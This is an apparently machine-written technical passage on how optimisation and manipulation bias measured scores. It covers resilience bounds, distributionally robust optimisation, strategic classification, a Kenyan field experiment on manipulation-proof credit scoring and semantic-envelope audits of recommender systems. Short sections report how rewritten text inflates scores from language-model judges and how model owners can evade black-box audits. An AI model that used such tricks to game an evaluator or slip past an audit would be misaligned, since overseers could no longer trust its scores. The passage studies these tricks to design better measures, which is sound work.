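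### Why two resilient candidates must agree

Suppose a statistician observes data with distribution O, which lies within total variation distance ε of the true distribution P. The statistician also knows that P is (ρ, 2ε)-resilient, with ε below one half. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) prove in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that this is enough to recover the mean of P to within 2ρ.

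Let P₁ and P₂ be any two members of the class within ε of O. By the triangle inequality, they are at most 2ε apart. Now take the smaller of P₁(x) and P₂(x) at every outcome x. These values add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is at least 1 − 2ε. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a distribution R with

R(x) ≤ P₁(x)/(1 − 2ε) and R(x) ≤ P₂(x)/(1 − 2ε).

Deleting at most 2ε of either distribution therefore produces R. By resilience, the mean of R is within ρ of each distribution's mean, so the two means differ by at most 2ρ.

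Since P is a candidate, the statistician can pick any other candidate and report its mean. Minimum-distance estimation picks the member of the class closest to O. The statistician doesn't need to know ε to do this, because the closest member is at least as close to O as P is.

An adversary who can only add data does less damage. Steinhardt and colleagues show that resilience to deleting a fraction ε/(1 − ε) is then enough, because two sets that each contain a fraction 1 − ε of the observed points share at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of them. At ε = 0.1, the deleted fraction is 0.11 instead of 0.2.

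The modulus of continuity is the largest difference in means between two members of the class that are at most 2ε apart. Zhu and colleagues credit David Donoho and Richard Liu with showing in 1988 that the error of minimum-distance estimation never exceeds the modulus. No method can have a worst-case error below half the modulus. If two members are 2ε apart and their means differ by m, their equal mixture lies within ε of both. As in the proof that the median has the smallest maximum bias, any estimate from that mixture is at least m/2 from one of the means.

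Minimum-distance estimation needs an adjustment for real samples, because any finite sample from a continuous distribution is at total variation distance 1 from it. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare only the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. If two distributions differ by at most δ in each of these probabilities, deleting the top δ of the one with the higher mean and the bottom δ of the other makes their means meet or cross. So if both distributions are (ρ, δ)-resilient, their original means still differ by at most 2ρ. For a single score, the sampling error falls to about the size of the contamination effect once the sample has around 1/ε² points.

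Resilience also extends to quantities other than means, such as the line that best predicts one variable from several others. Generalised resilience requires that the best line for the whole distribution still predicts well after any small deletion, and that any line that predicts well after some small deletion also predicts well on the whole distribution. If P₁ and P₂ both have this property and are close, the best line for P₁ predicts well on their common part R, and therefore also on P₂.

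Light tails alone don't guarantee this. Suppose one input is zero in 99.5 percent of cases. Deleting the other 0.5 percent removes all evidence about that input's effect, so a line can fit the remaining data perfectly and be badly wrong about the deleted cases. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no combination of inputs gets most of its variance from a few rare cases.

### Rates for bounded variance and light tails

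For errors with standard deviation σ, the earlier bound for density-ratio caps limits the effect of deleting a fraction δ to σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). Setting δ = 2ε and doubling gives

estimation error ≤ 2σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)),

which is of order √ε.

For sub-Gaussian errors, selecting the top fraction δ uses log(1/δ) nats of KL divergence, so the average there is at most σ√(2 log(1/δ)) above the mean. The identity turns this into a limit on the effect of deletion, and hence

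estimation error ≤ 2σ × (δ/(1 − δ)) × √(2 log(1/δ)), with δ = 2ε.

This is of order ε√(log(1/ε)). Zhu and colleagues show that no estimator can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. For normal data, the median has a smaller error, of order ε, because the statistician knows the exact shape of the distribution.

The next table compares these limits with the bias from an optimiser that keeps only the top fraction ε. All figures are in units of σ and rounded up.

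| ε | Estimation error, bounded variance | Estimation error, sub-Gaussian | Selection bias, bounded variance | Selection bias, sub-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.286 | 0.115 | 9.95 | 3.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 31.61 | 3.72 |

A smaller ε helps the statistician, who has less bad data to handle, but lets an optimiser create more bias. In both settings, light tails matter most when ε is small.

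The two theories correspond most closely when most of the data are bad. Suppose only a fraction α < 1/2 of the data is genuine. No method can guarantee finding the true mean, but Steinhardt and colleagues show how to produce a list of about 2/α candidates, at least one of which is near it, so picking one at random succeeds with probability at least α/2. If the genuine data have a bounded k-th moment, the error of a successful pick is of order α^(−1/k). The bias from selecting the top fraction α of a distribution with the same moment bound grows at the same rate.

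### Small changes to every outcome

Total variation distance suits an adversary who changes a few records completely. It works poorly for an optimiser that changes every outcome slightly, for instance by making each answer a few words longer, because the old and new distributions may then have no outcomes in common.

The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) measures such changes. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn P into Q, given some measure of distance between outcomes. Suppose the error X never changes by more than L per unit of distance, so that L is a Lipschitz constant of X. However someone matches each original outcome x with a new outcome y,

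E_Q[X] − E_P[X] = E[X(y) − X(x)] ≤ L × E[distance from x to y].

The matching with the smallest average distance gives

bias ≤ L × W(P, Q).

Some function with Lipschitz constant L attains this limit, so an evaluator who knows only L can't derive a tighter one. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a classical theorem that *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses.

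In the grader example, suppose the overvalued phrase has three words and every flawed answer differs from every correct one by at least three word edits. The Lipschitz constant is then 10/3 points per word. If an optimiser inserts the phrase to raise the share of flawed answers from 1 to 10 percent, it edits an average of 0.09 × 3 = 0.27 words per answer. The bound is 0.27 × 10/3 = 0.9 points, which equals the actual bias. A budget averaging one edited word per answer would allow a bias of up to 3.3 points.

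The bound still holds if no answer contained the phrase before optimisation, a case that density-ratio, KL and chi-squared budgets exclude by assumption. But the Lipschitz constant must hold for every outcome the optimiser can reach, including kinds of answer that nobody has checked. If adding a single character can change the error by 10 points, even a small distance allows a large bias.

If the error grows with the square of the distance, it has no Lipschitz constant and the bias has no limit. Moving one outcome in a million by a million units is an average move of only 1 unit, but it raises the average square by about a million. Zhu and colleagues show that a statistician can still estimate an average square after this kind of contamination, as long as the clean data have a bounded fourth moment. Their proof moves points towards the mean instead of deleting them, and shows that such moves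 can take two nearby distributions to a common midpoint. An evaluator of an optimised system can't use this result to limit the bias, because the moment condition restricts only the clean distribution and the optimiser determines the contaminated one.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a given set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. If the decision is fixed, the loss is the error X, and the set contains every distribution within the optimiser's budget, then finding the worst distribution is the same as finding the worst-case bias.

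The divergence budgets have a common dual form, which replaces a search over distributions with a search over two numbers. Let w = Q/P and suppose the budget is E_P[φ(w)] ≤ K for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Let φ*(s) be the largest value of sw − φ(w) over all w ≥ 0. By definition, sw ≤ φ(w) + φ*(s). Setting s = (X − t)/β, multiplying by β and averaging under P gives

E_Q[X] ≤ t + βK + β E_P[φ*((X − t)/β)].

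This holds for every number t and every positive β. Under mild conditions, the smallest value of the right-hand side equals the worst-case average error. The number β is a price per unit of budget, like the price per nat in a KL penalty. Particular choices of φ give the bounds that earlier sections derived separately:

| Budget | φ(w) | φ*(s) | Resulting limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
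| Density-ratio cap of 1/q | 0 up to 1/q, infinite above | max(s, 0)/q | t + E_P[max(X − t, 0)]/q |
| KL divergence of K | w log w − w + 1 | e^s − 1 | βK + β log E_P[e^(X/β)] |
| Chi-squared divergence of K | (w − 1)² | at most s + s²/4 | μ + σ√K |

The Wasserstein budget has a similar dual. If the optimiser can move probability an average distance of at most K, then for every β ≥ 0,

E_Q[X] ≤ βK + E_P[max over y of (X(y) − β × distance from x to y)].

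The second term describes an optimiser that incurs a penalty of β per unit of distance and moves each outcome to wherever the net gain is largest. If β equals the Lipschitz constant L, no move produces a net gain, and the right-hand side becomes μ + LK.

For very small budgets, all smooth divergences behave alike. Blanchet and colleagues review a theorem for bounded losses under which the worst-case average exceeds μ by

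σ√(2K/φ″(1)),

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to K. For KL divergence φ″(1) = 1, so the leading term is σ√(2K), where σ is the ordinary standard deviation. This is the formula that failed for the grader at larger budgets. Raising the share of flawed answers from 1 to 1.1 percent costs about 0.00005 nats and creates a bias of 0.0100, and the formula gives 0.0098. It is therefore a good approximation for slight optimisation, but even then it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

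DRO over a total variation budget often has no useful solution. If an adversary can move even a tiny fraction of the probability anywhere and the loss is unbounded, the worst-case loss is infinite for every decision. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers usually avoid this by assuming bounded losses, using a stricter divergence, or combining Lipschitz losses with a Wasserstein budget. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) aims to make contamination-based DRO workable for continuous, unbounded data.

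### Where the two theories part

Blanchet and colleagues emphasise that in robust statistics the adversary corrupts the data before the statistician chooses an estimate, whereas in DRO the distribution changes after the decision is made. The statistician can therefore look for a plausible clean distribution behind the corrupted data and fit that. Kuhn and colleagues report that an optimistic version of DRO, which assumes the best distribution in the set instead of the worst, reproduces many robust estimators. An evaluator who publishes a proxy and then lets a system train on it can't respond in this way, because the optimiser moves last.

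The two problems can occur one after the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models a case where someone contaminates the training data and conditions then change before deployment. Suppose a teacher estimates the grader's average error from a large sample of answers, but someone has removed the flawed 1 percent. The teacher estimates 0 instead of 0.1, which is a small mistake by the standards of robust statistics. An optimiser with a density-ratio cap of 100 can turn this mistake into a bias of 9.9 points that the teacher's estimate would have ruled out.

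An optimiser can also replace far more of the data than any robust estimator can withstand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces a distribution at total variation distance 0.99 from its reference, while the breakdown point of an equivariant location estimator is at most one half. The bias can still be finite because the quantilizer only chooses among outcomes that already occur under the reference distribution. A contaminating adversary without that restriction can move an ordinary average without limit by changing one record. A useful bound on the bias therefore depends on which changes are possible as well as on the fraction of data changed.

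The two theories also estimate different quantities. A statistician wants the mean of the clean distribution P and treats any movement away from it as error. An evaluator of an optimised system wants E_Q[V], the true value of what the system produces after optimisation. The developer may have intended the move from P to Q, so correcting the results back to P would remove the real improvement along with the bias.

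For the same reason, the two problems call for opposite treatment of outliers. A robust estimate of the grader's typical error should give little weight to the rare answer with ten undeserved points. Someone predicting the effect of optimisation should pay most attention to that answer, because the optimiser may produce it every time. As Zhu and colleagues note, the worst distribution in DRO tends to push outlying points even further out, whereas a robust estimator is meant to limit their influence. They find that allowing only well-behaved distributions in the DRO problem can reconcile the two approaches. This restriction makes sense for a statistician who knows that the clean data are well behaved, but an optimiser's output may not be.

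A measure can therefore resist contamination well but optimisation badly. *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* (Wang, 2021) compares two measures of financial risk, value-at-risk at the 99 percent level and expected shortfall for the worst 2.5 percent of losses. This value-at-risk is the loss that a bank exceeds with a probability of 1 percent. By the classical standard, value-at-risk is more robust than expected shortfall, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss hardly affects it but can raise expected shortfall without limit.

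This comparison assumes that the bank holds the same investments whichever measure the regulator uses. But once a regulator chooses value-at-risk, banks have a reason to hold investments whose large losses are just rare enough not to count. Suppose a bank believes it has a 0.9 percent chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its value-at-risk is 0. If the true chance is 1.1 percent, value-at-risk jumps to 1,000, while expected shortfall rises only from 360 to 440. Wang proves that, under general conditions, minimising value-at-risk leads to an investment with such a jump. Under slightly stronger conditions, some investment that minimises expected shortfall has no jump, so a small mistake in the bank's model causes only a small mistake in the reported risk.

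Wang cites the Swiss bank UBS as a real example. Its risk systems treated top-rated bundles of debt as practically riskless, even though the bundles paid a premium. UBS increased its holdings of them more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007.

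## Manipulation that costs the optimiser something

A bank that rearranges its investments to suit a risk measure has to find, buy and finance the new ones. Most people and firms that want a higher score also have to spend money, time or effort, and they stop when another point is worth less than what they would spend to get it. An evaluator who knows how much they have to spend can bound the bias without assuming a limit on the distance between the reference and optimised distributions.

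### A published rule and the people who respond to it

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy them just to get their child admitted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. The Contestant sees the rule and may then change their features, at a cost that both players know. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, while the Contestant wants to be accepted without too high a cost.

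Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so passing is worth 2. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected changes their features only if the cheapest way to pass costs less than 2. If each book costs 0.04, nobody buys 50 or more. A school that wants to admit families with more than 100 books can therefore set the pass mark at 150. Families that start with more than 100 but fewer than 150 will buy enough to reach it, and those with 100 or fewer will buy none. The school classifies every family correctly, but a family with 101 books has to spend 1.96 on books it doesn't need.

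The same reasoning bounds the bias of any score. If nobody incurs a cost greater than a gain G, a person's error can rise by no more than the largest increase available at a cost of G. This resembles the Wasserstein bound, but it uses cost instead of distance, and the limit applies to each person instead of to the average.

Finding the best rule is harder than bounding the bias of a given one. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable, meaning that moving from x to y costs c₂(y) − c₁(x), or nothing if that is negative. For general costs, they prove that closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can find even a local optimum unless P = PLS, which would mean that a large class of local-search problems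 has fast solutions.

### The bias of a linear score

Let the score be a weighted sum of features, U = w·x, where w now stands for the weights. Each extra point earns a reward β, and changing the features by d costs (k/2)|d|², so each further unit of change costs more than the last. A person chooses d to maximise

β w·d − (k/2)|d|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = βw/k, and the score rises by

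w·d = β|w|²/k.

With w = (1, 2), β = 1 and k = 2, people raise the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1. The score rises by 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 points. Manipulation costs them 1.25, half of what they gain.

This derivation assumes that people respond optimally. A weaker assumption is that they don't spend more than they gain, so that

(k/2)|d|² ≤ β w·d ≤ β|w||d|.

If people put too much effort into gaming but don't end up worse off for it, |d| is at most 2β|w|/k. The score then rises by at most 2β|w|²/k, which is double the formula and comes to 5 points in the example.

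If people instead gain G for reaching a pass mark, nobody raises their score by more than |w|√(2G/k), because raising it by s points costs at least ks²/(2|w|²). With G = 2 and the same weights and costs, the limit is 3.16 points. People further below the mark than this do nothing, and people already above it have no reason to change.

### Real improvement and gaming

The rise in the score is all bias only if the changes do nothing for the true objective. Suppose that changing the features by d raises the true objective by v·d. The true gain is then βv·w/k, and the bias is

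β(|w|² − v·w)/k.

In the example, suppose the first feature is hours of study and the second is the number of model answers a student has memorised. If each hour of study raises true knowledge by one point and memorising adds nothing, then v = (1, 0). Of the 2.5-point rise, 0.5 is a real gain in knowledge and 2 is bias.

If memorising also displaces knowledge, so that v = (1, −1), knowledge falls by 0.5 and the bias is 3 points, more than the rise in the score. The formula β|w|²/k is therefore an upper limit on the bias only if the response as a whole doesn't harm the true objective.

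An evaluator who fits a model to existing data learns w but not v. As in causal Goodhart, the number of books in a home may predict success at school very well even if buying more of them has no effect.

### Unequal ability to game

If everyone has the same k, all scores in the example rise by 2.5 points. The ranking stays the same, and the evaluator can subtract 2.5 from each score.

Suppose that k is 1 for half of the people and 5 for the other half. Their scores rise by 5 points and 1 point respectively, so someone with low costs can overtake anyone with high costs who was less than 4 points ahead. The average rise is 3 points. Using the average cost, k = 3, in the formula would understate this as 1.67 points, because the average bias depends on the average of 1/k. A few people with very low k may account for most of the bias.

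Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse how much information this destroys. Each person has a natural action η, which is what they would do without incentives, and a gaming ability γ. A designer who puts weight b on the observed behaviour x sees

x = η + mbγ,

where m measures how easy manipulation is for everyone. This is the linear response again, with k = 1/(mγ). The designer wants to give each person an allocation, such as a loan or a search ranking, that matches η. But a high x may come from a high η or a high γ, and Frankel and Kartik describe the two as "muddled".

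If γ and η are uncorrelated with variance 1, and m = 1, then the average squared error, after the designer has subtracted the average shift, is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term comes from making too little use of real differences between people, and the second from rewarding differences in gaming ability.

| Designer | Weight b | Share of variation in x due to η | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
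| Ignores the data | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Chooses the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Expects no manipulation | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody manipulated the data, but once people respond to that weight, the designer does no better than by ignoring the data. When the designer refits the rule to the new behaviour, people change their behaviour again. After enough rounds the weight settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data people produce in response to it.

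Frankel and Kartik prove that this weight is still too high. Lowering it slightly makes people game less, which makes the data more informative, and this gain is proportional to the size of the reduction. Accuracy on the existing data falls only in proportion to the square of the reduction, because the weight was already the best choice for those data. A small reduction therefore always helps.

The designer has to commit to the lower weight, because the resulting data seem to justify a higher one. When b is 0.59, a regression on those data gives a coefficient of 0.74. Competition makes commitment even harder, because a bank that underweights credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. A competitive market therefore tends towards the fixed point, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve on that outcome.

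The best weight is below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between natural action and gaming ability, but it isn't always below the weight a designer would choose if nobody manipulated. If sellers of bad products are the most willing to buy fake reviews, for example, gaming narrows the gap between the observed ratings of good and bad products, and the designer may need a weight above 1 to restore it. The result can also reverse if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself, as a university might if students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in later courses.

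### Training a model that expects manipulation

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse models that are trained on honest data and then used on people who know the model. They find that with quadratic costs, the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, as in the formula above. Ridge regression, a standard method for preventing a model from fitting noise, penalises the same sum, so it also discourages gaming.

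Suppose two features are nearly identical in the training data, so that any weights adding up to 3 predict equally well. With β = 1 and k = 2, putting all the weight on one feature gives a bias of 9/2 = 4.5. Splitting it equally, as ridge regression tends to do, gives (2.25 + 2.25)/2 = 2.25.

Lasso, another common method, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Hennessy and Goodhart derive this penalty as the limiting case when costs become extremely steep. If changing a feature costs almost nothing up to one unit and a prohibitive amount beyond it, everyone moves each feature by about one unit, whatever its weight. The bias is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 in both cases, so spreading the weight does not reduce it.

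Neither penalty is right if costs depend on the percentage change. Suppose changing a feature by a fraction f of its natural size x costs (k/2)f². The best response is f = βwx/k, which raises the score by βw²x²/k. Someone whose feature is naturally ten times as large gains a hundred times as many points from gaming, even though k is the same for everyone.

Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy is to judge each candidate set of weights on the data it would produce. For each candidate, the designer calculates how people would change their features in response, applies those changes to the training data, and measures the prediction error. To do this, the designer must know the costs of manipulation.

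Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, use the same idea and estimate the costs by experiment. They allow a separate cost for each feature, and for interactions between features, by replacing k with a matrix C. With β = 1, their rule minimises the average of

(y − w₀ − w·(x + C⁻¹w))²,

where y is the correct decision, w₀ is a constant and x is the person's natural behaviour. C also varies between people.

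They first tested it on simulated data chosen to show how standard methods can fail. In this data, the most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to change, and some people could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as others.

| Rule | Squared error without manipulation | Squared error with manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
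| Refitted 100 times on all data so far | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Robust rule, costs known | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust rule, costs misestimated | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The robust rule is much worse than ordinary regression if nobody manipulates, because it gives little weight to the best predictor. Refitting eventually approaches the robust rule's accuracy, but only after the designer publishes many bad rules. When the designer refitted using only the latest round of data, the weights swung back and forth without settling. In the last row, the designer ignored interactions between behaviours and believed manipulation cost twice as much as it did. This raised the error more than fivefold, but the error was still far below ordinary regression's.

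### A field experiment in Kenya

In Kenya, lending apps use records of how people use their phones to decide who gets loans, and borrowers have learned to change their behaviour to raise their credit limits. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these products and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

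In some weeks of the experiment, participants received no incentive, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid them a randomly chosen amount for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, which showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. One extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while one extra cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to only about one more call. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th.

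In the last part, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard lasso rule or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or showed participants the formula. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in dollars.

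| Rule | Income | Income, intelligence and phone activity combined |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, secret | 3.24 | 4.00 |
| Robust, secret | 3.23 | 3.80 |
| Standard, published | 3.87 | 4.93 |
| Robust, published | 3.66 | 4.31 |

A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates the loss from publishing the rule at 23 percent for the standard rule and 9.3 percent for the robust one, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Switching to the robust rule therefore reduced the loss by 59 percent, with a standard error of 18.7 points.

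The combined result is fairly strong evidence that the method helps, but the income result is weak on its own. Participants who saw the standard income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, with standard errors of 9 and 15. At the rule's prices, these changes were worth only about 13 cents in an average payment of 3.30 dollars. An average shift that small can't explain why the error rose from 3.24 to 3.87 dollars. The rise must be due to large differences between participants or to chance, which is possible because each figure comes from fewer than 100 participant-weeks. Phone use was also a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining less than 2 percent of its variation in a three-feature model.

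Like Frankel and Kartik, Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing the measured behaviour never changes the true quantity. This is reasonable when the behaviour is texting and the true quantity is income. Their method would need an extension for an exam, where some students respond to the incentive by learning the material.

### Why the cost estimate matters

The bias β|w|²/k is inversely proportional to k, so if k is wrong by some factor, the bound is wrong by the same factor. In the two-feature example, reducing k from 2 to 0.2 raises the bias from 2.5 to 25 points, and the bias grows without limit as k approaches zero. If an evaluator knows only that k lies between 1 and 4, the safe bound uses k = 1 and is 5 points.

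Measuring manipulation costs by experiment is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 177 people, including experts, research assistants and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. A bound that used them would tend to be too loose, which is safer than being too tight.

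Answers to hypothetical questions in another survey would be more dangerous to rely on. In their 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren and colleagues report that the survey answers implied a cost of 3.8 cents per squared text for outgoing texts, while the experiment had found 0.035. For outgoing calls, the survey figure was 5.4 and the experimental figure was 0.48. The survey estimates were therefore similar for behaviours that differed enormously in how easy they were to change.

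These mistakes had little effect on the robust income rule's accuracy. Under the researchers' model, the rule's error once it was published would be $3.64 with the survey's costs and $3.59 with the measured ones, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule. The mistakes would affect a bias bound much more. For a rule that deducts half a cent per text, the formula predicts a bias from texting of about 7 cents with the measured cost and less than a tenth of a cent with the survey's.

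Costs can also fall after they are measured. Björkegren and colleagues tried to anticipate this by holding focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, then discussing such methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring hackers to find security flaws, but it can't reveal methods that nobody in the focus groups thought of. Audits that specify the permitted manipulations in advance need no cost estimate, but they also miss methods that nobody anticipated.

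The quadratic formula changes smoothly as costs fall, but many real costs are fixed, such as the cost of finding a loophole. In the grader example, the overvalued phrase is worth ten points. If each student values a point at 1 and finding the phrase costs 12, nobody looks for it and the bias is zero. Once one student posts it online, the cost for everyone else falls to nearly zero and the bias jumps to 9.9 points.

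## Designing a metric that manipulation cannot move far

An evaluator who cannot keep a loophole hard to exploit can try to design a score that hardly changes when someone exploits it. Burnat and Davidson (2026) apply this approach to audits of online platforms in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. A regulator measures how much harmful content a recommender system shows to children, and approves the system if the score is within a set limit. The platform knows the rule and controls the thumbnails, captions and paraphrases, so it can show the same harmful item in a form that the regulator's classifier scores lower.

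### Why scoring each variant fails

The regulator publishes a list of variants and groups those with the same meaning into classes. Each variant has a classifier score between 0 and 1. The measured score M is the average classifier score over all recommendations, and the true harm H is the share of recommendations that are harmful. The platform wants M to be low, so the dangerous errors are classifier scores that are too low.

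Suppose a harmful class contains one variant that scores 0.95 and another that scores 0.15. M is 0.95 if the platform shows only the first and 0.15 if it shows only the second, but H is 1 in both cases. The platform can change M this way in any class whose variants have different scores, so it can manipulate every direct score except one that gives all equivalent variants the same value.

### The semantic envelope

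Burnat and Davidson's repair, the semantic envelope, gives every variant the highest score the classifier gives to any variant in its class. Both variants above now score 0.95, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. No lower scores would be both consistent and cautious. Consistent scores are the same for every variant in a class, and cautious scores are never below the classifier's own, so the shared score must be at least the class maximum.

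Let the coverage α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. Each harmful recommendation contributes at least α to the total and each harmless one at least zero, so M ≥ αH, or

H ≤ M/α.

The regulator may also mislabel some variants. If at most a share η of recommendations can go to variants whose true harm differs from their class's label, these add at most η, and

H ≤ M/α + η.

In Burnat and Davidson's main example, α is 0.85 and the labels are correct. A budget of 0.20 then certifies that harm is at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, so the score understates harm by at most 0.035. Without the envelope, the regulator has to divide by the lowest score of any harmful variant, which is 0.10. The limit is then 0.20/0.10 = 2, which is uninformative because harm cannot exceed 1.

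They also calculated what a platform would do if it maximised its own utility, such as watch time, within this budget.

| Score given to each variant | Platform's utility | True harm | Certified limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.820 | 1.000 | none |
| The class average | 0.683 | 0.146 | 0.421 |
| The class maximum | 0.672 | 0.074 | 0.235 |

The class average also stops swapping, but its scores for harmful classes are closer to those for harmless ones. To certify 0.235 with it, the regulator would have to cut the budget to about 0.11, and the platform's utility would fall to 0.63. In 500 randomly generated examples, direct scoring always led to a true harm of 1. The envelope lowered this to 0.116 on average, and reduced the platform's average utility from 0.887 to 0.684. All these scores and utilities are invented, so the results show that the attack and the repair work as the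 theory predicts, but not how large either effect is on a real platform.

When people want to raise a score, the cautious choice is to give every member of a class the lowest score in that class. In the grader example, a teacher could put versions of an answer with and without the overvalued phrase in the same class. A flawed answer would then lose its ten undeserved points. This works only if the teacher already knows that the phrase adds nothing.

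### What the certificate needs

A single harmful class that the classifier misses can make the certificate useless. If every variant in that class scores at most 0.05, the limit at a budget of 0.20 is 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified.

The bound η on labelling error has to hold for the worst variant. Suppose raters agree with the labels 82 percent of the time on average. The platform could still direct all its recommendations to one mislabelled variant, so η would have to be 1. If the regulator can show that each label has at most an 18 percent chance of being wrong, then with α = 0.90 the limit on expected harm is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18 ≈ 0.40.

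Stricter rules about which variants are equivalent reduce labelling errors but can reduce coverage. In one small example, raising the required confidence in equivalence from 0.70 to 0.90 split a harmful pair and left a variant with a score of 0.10 in its own class, so α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. Looser rules can increase labelling errors, because a chain of plausible matches can link two items that differ in harm.

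The model covers only swaps between variants on the published list. It leaves out new kinds of variant, lobbying over the list, tampering with the labels, attacks on the classifier, manipulation by users, and sampling error.

### Audits of a model that its owner can change

The envelope certificate assumes that the regulator can measure what the platform shows. A regulator who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs faces another problem, because the owner may change the model between queries or after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study this problem for a regulator estimating the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. They assume the owner must never contradict an earlier answer. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it is close to the true gap for every model the owner could be using that fits those answers.

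How well this works depends on the range of possible models. Suppose a lender must accept everyone above some cut-off on a credit score with 1,000 possible values. Repeatedly halving the range finds the cut-off in at most ten queries, and the lender can't then move it without contradicting an earlier answer.

Now suppose the model can treat every applicant separately. The regulator queries 100 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, and the model accepts 60 of each. The owner can still accept the remaining 900 applicants in one group and reject the remaining 900 in the other, which opens a gap of 90 percentage points in acceptance rates without contradicting any answer. Godinot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* that if a model can fit any data, no method of choosing queries does better than choosing them at random. In their experiments,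 higher-capacity models were harder to audit robustly.

A regulator can get a strong guarantee for a flexible model only by querying almost everyone. The guarantee takes few queries for simpler models, but it doesn't cover an owner who secretly uses a more flexible model than the regulator assumed.

### Medians of several graders

An evaluator can take the median score of several graders instead of repairing one grader. Suppose five graders score an answer and an adversary controls at most two of them. At least three scores are at or below the median, so at least one of these comes from an uncompromised grader. The same is true of the scores at or above the median. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest uncompromised scores, so if those scores are all within b of the correct score, the median is too.

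If three of five graders honestly give 6, 6.5 and 7 and an adversary sets the other two scores to 10, the median is 7 and the mean is 7.9. The median has a breakdown point of one half, so an adversary who controlled three of the five graders could set it to anything. When all five graders are honest and their errors are independent and normal, the standard error of the median is about 20 percent larger than that of the mean.

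The guarantee does not cover flaws that most graders share. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested how common such flaws are among language models used as judges. They rewrote peer reviews, summaries and answers without adding information, for example by exaggerating or hedging every claim, or by adding empty sentences. In 30 tests on each of four judges, the average score rose significantly in 18 to 26, depending on the judge.

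The judges were mostly vulnerable to the same tricks. All four gave significantly higher scores in 14 of the 30 tests, and at least three did so in 19. Taking the median of their scores would therefore offer little protection.

### Scoring rules and shared information

Some scores give people no reason to misreport in the first place. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, and later pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

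p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. They need an outcome that someone can eventually observe, and they don't stop a forecaster from influencing the outcome.

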